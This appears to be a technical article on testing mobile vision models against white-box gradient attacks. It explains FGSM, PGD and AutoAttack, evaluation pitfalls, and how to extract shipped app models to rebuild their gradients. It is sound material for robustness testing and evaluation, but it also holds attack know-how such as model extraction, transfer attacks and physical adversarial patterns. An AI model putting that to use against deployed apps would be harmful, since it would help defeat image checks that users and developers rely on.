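# Adversarial robustness of deployed mobile vision models under white-box gradient attacks

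## Mobile vision models and the attacks used to test them

An on-device vision model is a neural network stored and run on a phone to interpret or alter images. Apps use these models to sort photographs, cut people out of backgrounds, enlarge small pictures or find objects in a camera view. Adversarial robustness is how well a model's output stays correct when someone makes a small change to the input to cause an error. In a white-box gradient attack, the tester measures this by using the model's weights to compute which small changes would harm the output most, then applying them to the input.

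Developers put vision models on the phone so that users' pictures stay on the device, answers come faster and features work offline, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI. Every installed copy of the app therefore contains the model. A developer typically trains a network in a framework such as TensorFlow, converts it to a compact file (.tflite on Android, .mlmodel on Apple devices) and packs that file into the app. The conversion often includes quantisation, which stores the weights as low-precision integers. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting such files from theft, reports that nearly half of all deep-learning apps use TensorFlow Lite, the framework behind the .tflite format. The converted file supports inference (turning an input into an output) but offers no way to compute gradients. Ordinary app code resizes and normalises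 the picture before the model runs, then turns the resulting numbers into something the user can read.

### The networks phones run

Most compact vision networks descend from convolutional designs, in which small filters slide across the image. They save computation mainly by using depthwise separable convolutions. An ordinary 3×3 convolution from 64 input channels to 128 output channels needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 multiplications at each position. The separable version filters each channel alone (576 multiplications) and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution (8,192), for a total of 8,768, about an eighth as many. Google's MobileNet family is built on this method. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) traces it through later refinements and into detectors that predict all their boxes in one pass, such as SSD-MobileNet.

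Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other through attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the number of patches. Plain transformers are still poorly suited to phones. *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025) timed 190 of them on phone CPUs, because the frameworks for mobile GPUs lacked many of the operations they need. Hybrids, which combine convolution with attention, run better on phones. Le and colleagues cite EfficientFormer, whose lightest version takes about 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12, making it as fast as MobileNetV2 and more accurate. *MobileNetV4* (2024) also combines convolutional blocks with an attention layer designed for phone chips, and reports 87% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification dataset, at 3.8 milliseconds on a Pixel 8's accelerator.

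One app may hold several of these networks. *VisionAId* (2026) describes an Android assistant for visually impaired people that uses a small YOLO model to detect and outline objects, and a 143 MB image encoder to recognise the user's own belongings. In-app models used to be far smaller. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports a median size of 396 KB for 800 distinct models collected from Android apps in June 2021.

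A convenient public sample of current designs is MLPerf Mobile, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons that times phones on fixed reference models. MLCommons (2026) added language models in version 6.0 and kept tests such as object detection and super-resolution. For version 4.1, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists these vision models:

| Task | Output | Reference model | Dataset | Clean score |
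|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | one label | MobileNetV4 | ImageNet | 82.68% top-1 accuracy |
| Semantic segmentation | a label per pixel | MOSAIC | ADE20K, 32 classes | 59.8% mIoU |
| Super-resolution | a larger image | EDSR | OpenSR | 33 dB PSNR |
| Object detection | labelled boxes | MobileDETs | COCO 2017 | 0.285 mAP |

The classification, segmentation and detection scores are for the full-precision models. The version that runs on a phone is usually quantised, and it passes if it keeps a set share of the full-precision score, such as 98% for classification and 95% for detection. Shipped apps need not use these reference models. Janapa Reddi, Kanter and colleagues (2020) point out in *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* that app developers may design their own networks, so phones often run models that nobody outside the company knows.

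### Four outputs and four clean scores

A clean score is a model's score on unaltered test images. It is the level from which any attack starts.

In classification, the network gives every possible class a score, and the app reports the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that class is correct.

A segmentation model does the same for each pixel, so a 512×512 image yields 262,144 labels. Its usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for one class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that have it in either. mIoU is the average over classes, so each class counts equally regardless of its size. If background fills 90% of a two-class image and a model labels everything background, 90% of its pixels are right, but its mIoU is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45.

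Super-resolution has no labels at all. The model receives a small image and produces a larger one, which the tester compares with a true high-resolution original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) does this by pixel error:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The benchmark's 33 dB corresponds to an MSE of about 33, a typical error of not quite six levels out of 255. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows x and y of the two images by their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ:

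SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

with small constants c₁ and c₂ to keep the division stable. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and falls as local structure diverges. Geekbench (2023) scores super-resolution with SSIM in its own mobile benchmark, while MLPerf sets its target in PSNR.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with a true box of that class, measured as intersection over union, exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more of the true objects (higher recall) but usually admits more false boxes (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. The COCO convention also averages over ten overlap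 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is partly why a usable phone detector can score as low as 0.285.

### Loss, gradient and adversarial example

A loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image's pixels. The attacker chooses these adjustments using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes when each pixel value rises slightly.

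Take a greyscale image of four pixels with values 100, 90, 110 and 100, and a toy classifier that computes

s = 0.08x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.04x₃ − 0.03x₄ − 3.9

and answers "cat" when s is positive. Here s = 1.0. The usual conversion p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) gives "cat" a probability of 0.73, and the loss, −ln p, is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.022, +0.013, −0.011, +0.008), so the loss rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the second and fourth get brighter. Move each pixel by 8 levels in that direction. The image becomes 92, 98, 102, 108, the score falls to −0.6, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.35 and the answer flips. Brightening all four pixels by the same 8 levels would have raised the score to 1.32, and darkening all four would have left it at 0.68, still a cat. The damage comes from the direction of the change, and the gradient supplies the direction.

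The altered image is called an adversarial example. In Wu and colleagues' notation, f is the model, x is an image and y is its true label. An untargeted attack looks for an x′ close to x with f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack looks for one with f(x′) = y*, where y* is a particular wrong label. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values the attacker can change, compared with four pixels in the toy example, and many tiny contributions to the score can add up. Unlike the toy classifier, a deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and bringing the image back within the permitted budget whenever a step exceeds it.

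### How large a change counts as small

A norm of δ, the list of changes to the pixel values, measures how close the altered image is to x. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, √(Σδᵢ²). In the four-pixel example, the L∞ norm is 8 and the L2 norm is √(4 × 64) = 16.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation under the chosen norm. Under L∞ with pixel values from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets an attack change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The same budget is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 if the app rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1, and about 0.063 if it rescales them to run from −1 to 1.

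A budget of ε = 8 specifies the strength of an attack only if the norm and the scale are also given. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3,100. An L2 budget of 8, spread evenly over the image, would allow a change of roughly 0.02 of a level per value, which is lost when an 8-bit image file rounds to whole levels.

### What the attacker knows

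In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. For a model in a phone app, the attacker often has to extract the model file and rebuild it in a form that supports gradients. Researchers have published tools that automate this.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one. The attack relies on both models sharing the same weakness, which is plausible on phones because many developers fine-tune a public pretrained network instead of training their own. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identifies the public model an app's model was probably fine-tuned from and builds a close substitute from it. This attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps.

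Query-based attacks require only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, not the model's weights or a substitute model. The attacker perturbs the image, records how the model's confidence changes and estimates the gradient from the differences. Testing each value of a 224×224 colour image would take more than 150,000 runs for a single gradient, so practical methods sample far fewer directions and accept a noisier estimate. When the model runs on the attacker's own phone, no server limits or logs the queries. Another attack in the same survey combines querying with transfer. It records an app's outputs for many queries, trains a substitute on them and uses adversarial examples made on the substitute against the app.

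### What the attacker can touch

Besides knowing the model, an attacker must be able to feed it an altered image. Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong and less practical assumption for phone apps, because the user normally decides what the camera captures. The assumption holds when a user wants a doctored picture to pass a check on his own phone, since he controls every pixel. It holds more loosely when somebody sends a picture that the victim later opens in the app, although resizing or compression on the way may change the pixel values. An attacker who gets a victim to install a tampered copy of the app can also alter the image-processing code, but then he hardly needs a subtle perturbation.

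Other attackers can alter only the scene. Wu and colleagues computed a grid pattern for a tablecloth to fool an app that recognises hot dogs. The pattern raised the app's confidence that a knife lying on the tablecloth was a hot dog from 0.006 to 0.97. Physical attacks need to allow for changes in viewpoint, so they searched for the pattern over 50 images of the knife at different sizes and angles. A budget like ε = 8 does not describe physical attacks, because a tablecloth may change the pixels it covers by any amount.

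The digital white-box test is worth running even though few outsiders can edit pixels directly. It takes little effort, because the developer has the original trainable model and need not reverse-engineer anything, though the converted version that ships should still be tested. If the attack finds a harmful input within the budget, someone with less knowledge may find that input or one like it. An attack that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe, since it may have searched badly. Hiding the weights makes the search harder but doesn't make the model more stable, because an obfuscated model is meant to give the same answers as before. Ready-made protection is also scarce. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that adversarial attacks made up about a third of the attack literature, with no defence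 paper matched to them.

### Two meanings of "failure rate"

The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack against a given model reaches its goal. Some studies calculate it over only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, while others include all images. Under the first convention, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy (the share of all images still classified correctly under attack) of 40%.

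The model failure rate is the share of models in a collection whose damage scores exceed a threshold that the tester chooses. Wu and colleagues' headline figure, 56 of 100 in-app models, is a model failure rate. They score a classifier by the share of 20 test images whose predicted label changes under PGD. The model fails if its score exceeds 0.6, which means that at least 13 images change label. The figure for the transfer attack, 38 of 53, is also a share of a collection, in this case apps.

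Neither the average attack success rate nor the model failure rate can be calculated from the other. If an attack changes the label on 11 of 20 images for each of ten classifiers, the average success rate is 55% and the model failure rate at that threshold is zero. If it instead changes the label on 13 of 20 images for six of the classifiers and on none for the other four, the average success rate falls to 39% but the model failure rate rises to 60%. A reader therefore can't tell from "56% of models failed" how often an attack on any one of them would work, and moving the threshold would change the percentage even if the models stayed the same.

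## How projected gradient descent uses its budget and iterations

The less thoroughly an attack searches, the less informative its success rate is. How much of the permitted region PGD explores depends on the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. PGD grew out of a simpler attack that takes a single step.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget at once:

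x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The size of the entries doesn't matter because an L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately. Changing an unimportant pixel doesn't reduce how much an important one can change, so the attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. The four-pixel attack in the previous section was a single FGSM step with ε = 8.

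For a linear classifier with score s = w·x + b, no other attack within the budget does more damage. Each pixel value lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight, so the margin (how far the score lies above the decision threshold) falls by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

In the four-pixel example, the absolute weights add up to 0.20, so a budget of 8 lowers the margin by 1.6, from 1.0 to −0.6. The formula also gives the smallest budget that flips an image's classification, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 1.0/0.20, or 5 levels.

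The sum grows with the number of inputs. Take a linear classifier for 224×224 colour images, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.001. At ε = 8/255 the margin falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

A score of 4.7 corresponds to a probability of 99%, so the attack can take an image from near certainty to the threshold without changing any value by more than 3% of the range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the score typically shifts by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than under the attack.

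Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the linear case on handwritten digits. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of them before the attack and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, a type of deep network popular at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered with the same budget. The researchers concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

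That explanation is only partly right. Many networks are made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them. FGSM directions crossed more pieces than random directions. The gradient therefore changes along the path, and an attack that computes it only once, at the original image, may produce a poor adversarial example.

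### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single long step with a series of short ones, which they called the basic iterative method. After each step they clipped every pixel value so that it stayed within ε of the original and within the valid range from 0 to 255:

clip(zᵢ) = min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, zᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the original value and zᵢ the value after the step. With ε = 8, a nearly white value of 251 may fall by 8 but rise only by 4. Images with many very dark or very bright pixels thus leave the attacker less room than ε suggests, and the drop of 4.7 in the linear example assumes that no pixel runs into this limit.

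Each step changed a pixel value by one level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8, that gives ten steps, two more than needed to reach the edge of the budget. The team chose this rule heuristically to keep the computation manageable.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared FGSM with an iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but made little further progress until ε = 32. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below about 48, then stopped improving. Its step limit may be one reason. For budgets above 16, it allowed only four more steps than a pixel needed to reach the edge of the budget by moving in one direction,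 so a pixel that had moved the wrong way had few steps left to reverse.

### The PGD algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a standard optimisation problem: find the change δ within the budget that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. For an L∞ budget, each PGD step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y))),

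where α is the step size, t counts the steps and Π is the projection back into the permitted region. In this case the projection is the clipping already described, so the update is the same as in the basic iterative method. What Mądry's team added was a random starting point and repeated runs. A full attack on one image goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range.
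2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss and its gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step for the chosen number of iterations, and keep the most damaging image found so far.
6. Start again from a new random point if the test allows restarts. The attack succeeds on this image if any run succeeds.

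Suppose α = 2 and ε = 8, and a pixel value that began at 100 is now 107. If the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there as long as the gradient stays positive. If the gradient turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value starts moving down.

Random starts matter because the loss has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it. An attack that always starts at the original image follows one path and can find only one maximum. Mądry's team ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different images but with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would find much higher maxima.

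They also used PGD images to train networks to resist the attack, a method called adversarial training, and then tested these networks with attacks of increasing effort. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and to 45.8% under 20 steps. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they varied steps and restarts separately at ε = 0.3:

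| Steps | Accuracy with one start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 starts strengthened the attack more than adding 60 steps to a single run, but it required much more computation. Each step requires one gradient computation, so 20 runs of 40 steps require 800 per image, compared with 100 for the single longer run.

### How far the steps can travel

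The number of iterations is hard to interpret without the step size. Starting from the original image, K steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most Kα, and the projection caps the change at ε, so the usable budget is the smaller of the two. The settings below all have a nominal budget of 8/255, but their usable budgets differ widely.

| Steps | Step size | Largest possible change | Steps left after reaching the edge |
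|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.5/255 | 5/255 | never reaches it |
| 20 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 | 4 |
| 20 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16 |

With an ε of 8/255, an attack that takes ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel to the edge of the budget in four steps and use the other six to correct its direction. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move the pixel by only 5/255, so it never reaches the edge. In the linear example, the attack with smaller steps would lower the margin by about 3.0 instead of 4.7, although a paper would report the same ε for both attacks.

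Doubling the number of small steps from 10 to 20 therefore gives the attack more chances to change direction and also raises its usable budget from 5/255 to 8/255. A tester who sees more failures at 20 iterations than at 10 can't attribute the difference to better optimisation unless the shorter run could already reach the edge of the full budget. With steps of 2/255, both runs can reach it, so the comparison is fair.

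A random start can require more travel, because a pixel may begin at one edge and need to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. In the CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues, 7 steps of 2 levels could cover 14 of the 16 levels between the edges. Few pixels start far enough out for the missing 2 levels to matter, so most of the further drop in accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8% at 20 steps probably came from repeated correction.

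With large steps, such as 8 levels at a time, a pixel keeps overshooting the good values in between, and the loss stops rising even though a better image is nearby. No fixed step size suits both the early search and the final adjustment, so AutoAttack adapts the step size as it runs.

### The same ε at another resolution or in another norm

If an attack changes each of n values by the full L∞ budget ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, this is about 12.2 for a 224×224 colour image and about 27.8 for a 512×512 one. Phone classifiers often take the smaller size and segmentation models the larger, so the same L∞ budget can permit an L2 change more than twice as long for segmentation.

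A fixed L2 budget, spread evenly, allows a smaller change per value in larger images. A budget of 3 allows a change of about 2 levels per value at 224×224 but less than 1 level at 512×512. Dividing the L2 length by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives the root-mean-square change per value, which can be compared across image sizes.

No single factor converts attacks between the L∞ and L2 norms, so failure rates measured at "matching" budgets in the two norms are results of different tests. An L2 budget of 12.2 covers every change that L∞ 8/255 allows at 224×224, but it also lets an attacker turn 148 of the 150,528 values from black to white and leave the rest alone. The L2 version of PGD uses this freedom by stepping along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so pixels with a larger gradient change more. Its projection shrinks the whole change whenever it exceeds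 the budget.

### Damage against budget and damage against iterations

Budget and iterations have different effects, so they need separate plots. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tested 15 attacks against 16 defended models, plots accuracy against ε to show how much change a model tolerates, and accuracy against the number of iterations or queries to show how much work the attacker has to do. A model that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations takes more work to break than one that falls after 10, but an attacker who runs enough iterations breaks both completely. That difference offers little protection for an on-device model, because the attacker can run the iterations on their own computer.

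The attack needs enough iterations at every ε on the budget curve. In the appendix to the same benchmark, Dong, Fu and colleagues report a step size of 0.15ε and 20 white-box iterations, so the attack can move up to 3ε in total at any budget. With a step fixed at a set number of pixel levels, the attack could have moved too little at large budgets, as may have happened in Kurakin's experiment. For the iteration curve, the tester holds ε and the step size α constant, with α large enough for even the shortest run to reach the edge of the budget.

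Running a complete attack at each budget takes a lot of computation, so many testers look for the smallest ε at which the attack makes the model misclassify each image. If the attack succeeds at 8 levels, they try 4, then 2 or 6 depending on the outcome. Five trials narrow the answer to a quarter of a level. The accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose smallest successful ε is larger. Dong's team and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) both build their curves with this kind of binary search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the whole curve should replace the single fixed budget as the main result, and estimates it with attacks designed to search directly for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

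The curves also provide a check on the attack. Every change permitted at ε = 4 is also permitted at ε = 8, so a good attack can't succeed less often at the larger budget. If success falls, the attack's search is failing. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports an example from attacks on 18 ImageNet networks, which used images from a common set of 1,000 and tried to force particular wrong labels. A one-step attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, and its success rate fell as ε grew. Ten iterations were enough for a high success rate on every network, which shows that the networks were easy to fool and the one-step attack had failed because its single long step overshot.

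A curve from per-image binary search can hide this fault. Each image counts as broken at every budget above its breaking point, so the curve never falls, even if the attack would have failed at a larger ε. The check therefore requires a few separate runs at fixed budgets. The rule applies strictly only to the quantity that the attack tries to increase. A score that the loss only approximates, as in several of the vision tasks, can fluctuate slightly without indicating a fault.

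An attack with a large enough budget should succeed on every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for robustness tests, recommends raising the budget until success reaches 100%, since an unlimited attack can replace the picture with one from another class. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget just above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier then has to give them all the same answer, which is right at most 10% of the time in a test with ten equally common classes. Mądry's team used this argument against a paper that had claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

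Published evaluations still fail such simple checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) re-examined the AI-Guardian defence, whose designers had reported attack success below 30% even at an L∞ budget of 2.0, twice the pixel range. In several of their curves, attack success also fell as the budget rose. A better attack at ε = 0.25 forced the chosen wrong label on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to zero.

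Success should also level off as iterations increase. If it is still climbing when the run ends, the result depends on when the tester stopped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how far off such a result can be. It re-tested a defended CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.01, for which the original evaluation had reported an accuracy of 48.4%:

| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
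|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images left | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations changed nothing, so by this check it had converged at 10%. Yet all the remaining images had adversarial versions within the budget. A different attack found them by starting from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassified and following the decision boundary back towards the original. Another attack may therefore still succeed when more PGD iterations no longer help.

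*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) lists two further checks that can reveal such a problem. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. If either result is reversed, gradient masking is a likely cause.

Even a careful attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change, and an attack tries only some of these changes. The bound can be loose. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used an exact solver on very small networks to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In many instances, this change was 30% or 40% smaller than the best one from an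 iterative attack.

### AutoAttack and its adaptive step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove the need for testers to choose attack parameters. They objected that ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and doesn't adjust to the number of iterations left or to a loss that has stopped rising. In their experiments the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so a high iteration count alone was little evidence of a strong attack.

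Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. It also carries over part of the previous movement, which steadies the path. APGD decides whether to halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-iteration run fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The wider early gaps leave room to explore. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at that checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. With ε = 8/255, the step can shrink from 16 pixel levels to 8, 4, 2 and below. The tester sets only the number of iterations.

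The second change concerns the loss. Cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class used in the toy example, has a gradient that vanishes when the model is extremely confident. Suppose the three highest logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) are 10, 7 and 2, with the correct class first. Its probability is then about 95%, and there is a usable gradient. Multiply all logits by 100 and the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the computed probability rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

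DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

In the example it equals −3/8 before and after the multiplication, because the factor cancels. It becomes positive once another class scores higher than the correct one.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two use APGD, one on cross-entropy and the other on a version of DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it. On one defended CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB didn't lower accuracy and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The combination lowered it to 18.50%, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

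Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. The conjecture by Mądry's team held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, which lost only 3 points and ended at 44.04%. Other models lost far more, including one that fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

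The adaptive step explains only a small part of these corrections. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, average accuracy under attacks using cross-entropy loss was 54.84% for the fixed-step PGD variant that most often did best and 54.00% for APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered average accuracy to 48.53%. A tester who already has a well-chosen PGD step size is therefore likely to find more weaknesses by adding a second loss and a second kind of attack than by refining the step schedule.

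### PGD-100 against AutoAttack

A recent comparison shows how much long PGD runs still miss on image classifiers at ImageNet scale. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied whether robust networks sort images as people do. To describe their 21 networks, they give the accuracy of each under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack. All the figures come from the same random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. These are some of them:

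| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T-ConvStem | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem | 78.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 |

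AutoAttack left all 21 networks with lower accuracy than PGD did, by about 3 points on average. The two tests ranked the networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994 across the 17 networks that the team had not used to generate its images. Networks with similar accuracy can still switch order. The Wide ResNet-50-2 is 2.4 points ahead of the XCiT-S12 under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack. That 0.7-point gap is 7 images in 1,000, which is too small to call either network more robust.

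PGD-100 is therefore adequate for roughly ranking networks like these, as long as all of them are tested with the same attack. Comparing one network's PGD result with another's AutoAttack result could show a gap of up to 6 points even if the networks are equally robust. It is uncertain how well this applies to phones, because all 21 networks were adversarially trained and the smallest has 22.8 million parameters, far more than many mobile models. The choice of attack often matters less for a network without adversarial training, since PGD alone can bring its accuracy close to zero.

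### Following PGD runs step by step

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happens during the run as well as at its end. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing, and a small network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version normally, one against PGD at ε = 0.1 and one against PGD at ε = 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The robustness test took 20 steps of 0.25ε from three random starts on all 10,000 test images:

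| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Against ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Against ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained versions score nearly the same at ε = 0.1 but differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2. This is a strong reason to plot results across the full range of budgets instead of testing at only one.

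Durgule recorded the loss at each step of a single run at ε = 0.1 on each of 3,000 images that the model had classified correctly. The average loss rose quickly and levelled off before the twentieth step in all three versions, so the runs had converged in the sense described above. The two adversarially trained versions ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but differed by 60 points in robust accuracy, and Durgule concludes that loss curves don't measure robustness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the losses were recorded at ε = 0.1 and the accuracy difference at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were almost as close as the losses. The data support the narrower conclusion that a smooth, converged run at one budget doesn't predict the outcome at another.

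Durgule also measured how closely the gradients at consecutive steps agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the run, agreement averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The attack's early direction was therefore less steady against the second, more robust network, so a single long step is a particularly poor test of it.

The three versions differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong label. The normally trained network usually failed at the first step, the version trained at ε = 0.1 failed after widely varying numbers of steps, and the version trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. But these counts depend on the step size. Here the first step moved a pixel value by up to 0.025, more than 6 levels out of 255, after a random start that could already have shifted it by 25 levels. With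 smaller steps, the same network would have appeared to withstand the attack for longer.

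## Recovering gradients from a model shipped in an app

The model file in an app usually can't produce the gradients that PGD needs, even when it contains every weight. To attack the shipped model, a tester has to rebuild it in a framework that supports training and check that the copy behaves like the original, because otherwise the attack would measure the robustness of a different network.

### Why a shipped model gives no gradients

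To compute a gradient, a training framework runs the network forwards and stores the output of every operator (a single computation step, such as a convolution). It then works back from the loss to the image, multiplying the operators' derivatives. TensorFlow Lite runs only the forward pass. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao et al., 2024) points out that TensorFlow Lite gives access to neither gradients nor intermediate results.

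Converting a network for the phone also changes it. The converter fuses steps that a phone can compute together, such as a convolution and the normalisation that follows it, and some of the operators it uses exist only in the mobile runtime. Developers can write operations that the runtime lacks in C or C++ and give them any name. A tool that later converts the model can read the name of such a custom operator but has no description of what it computes.

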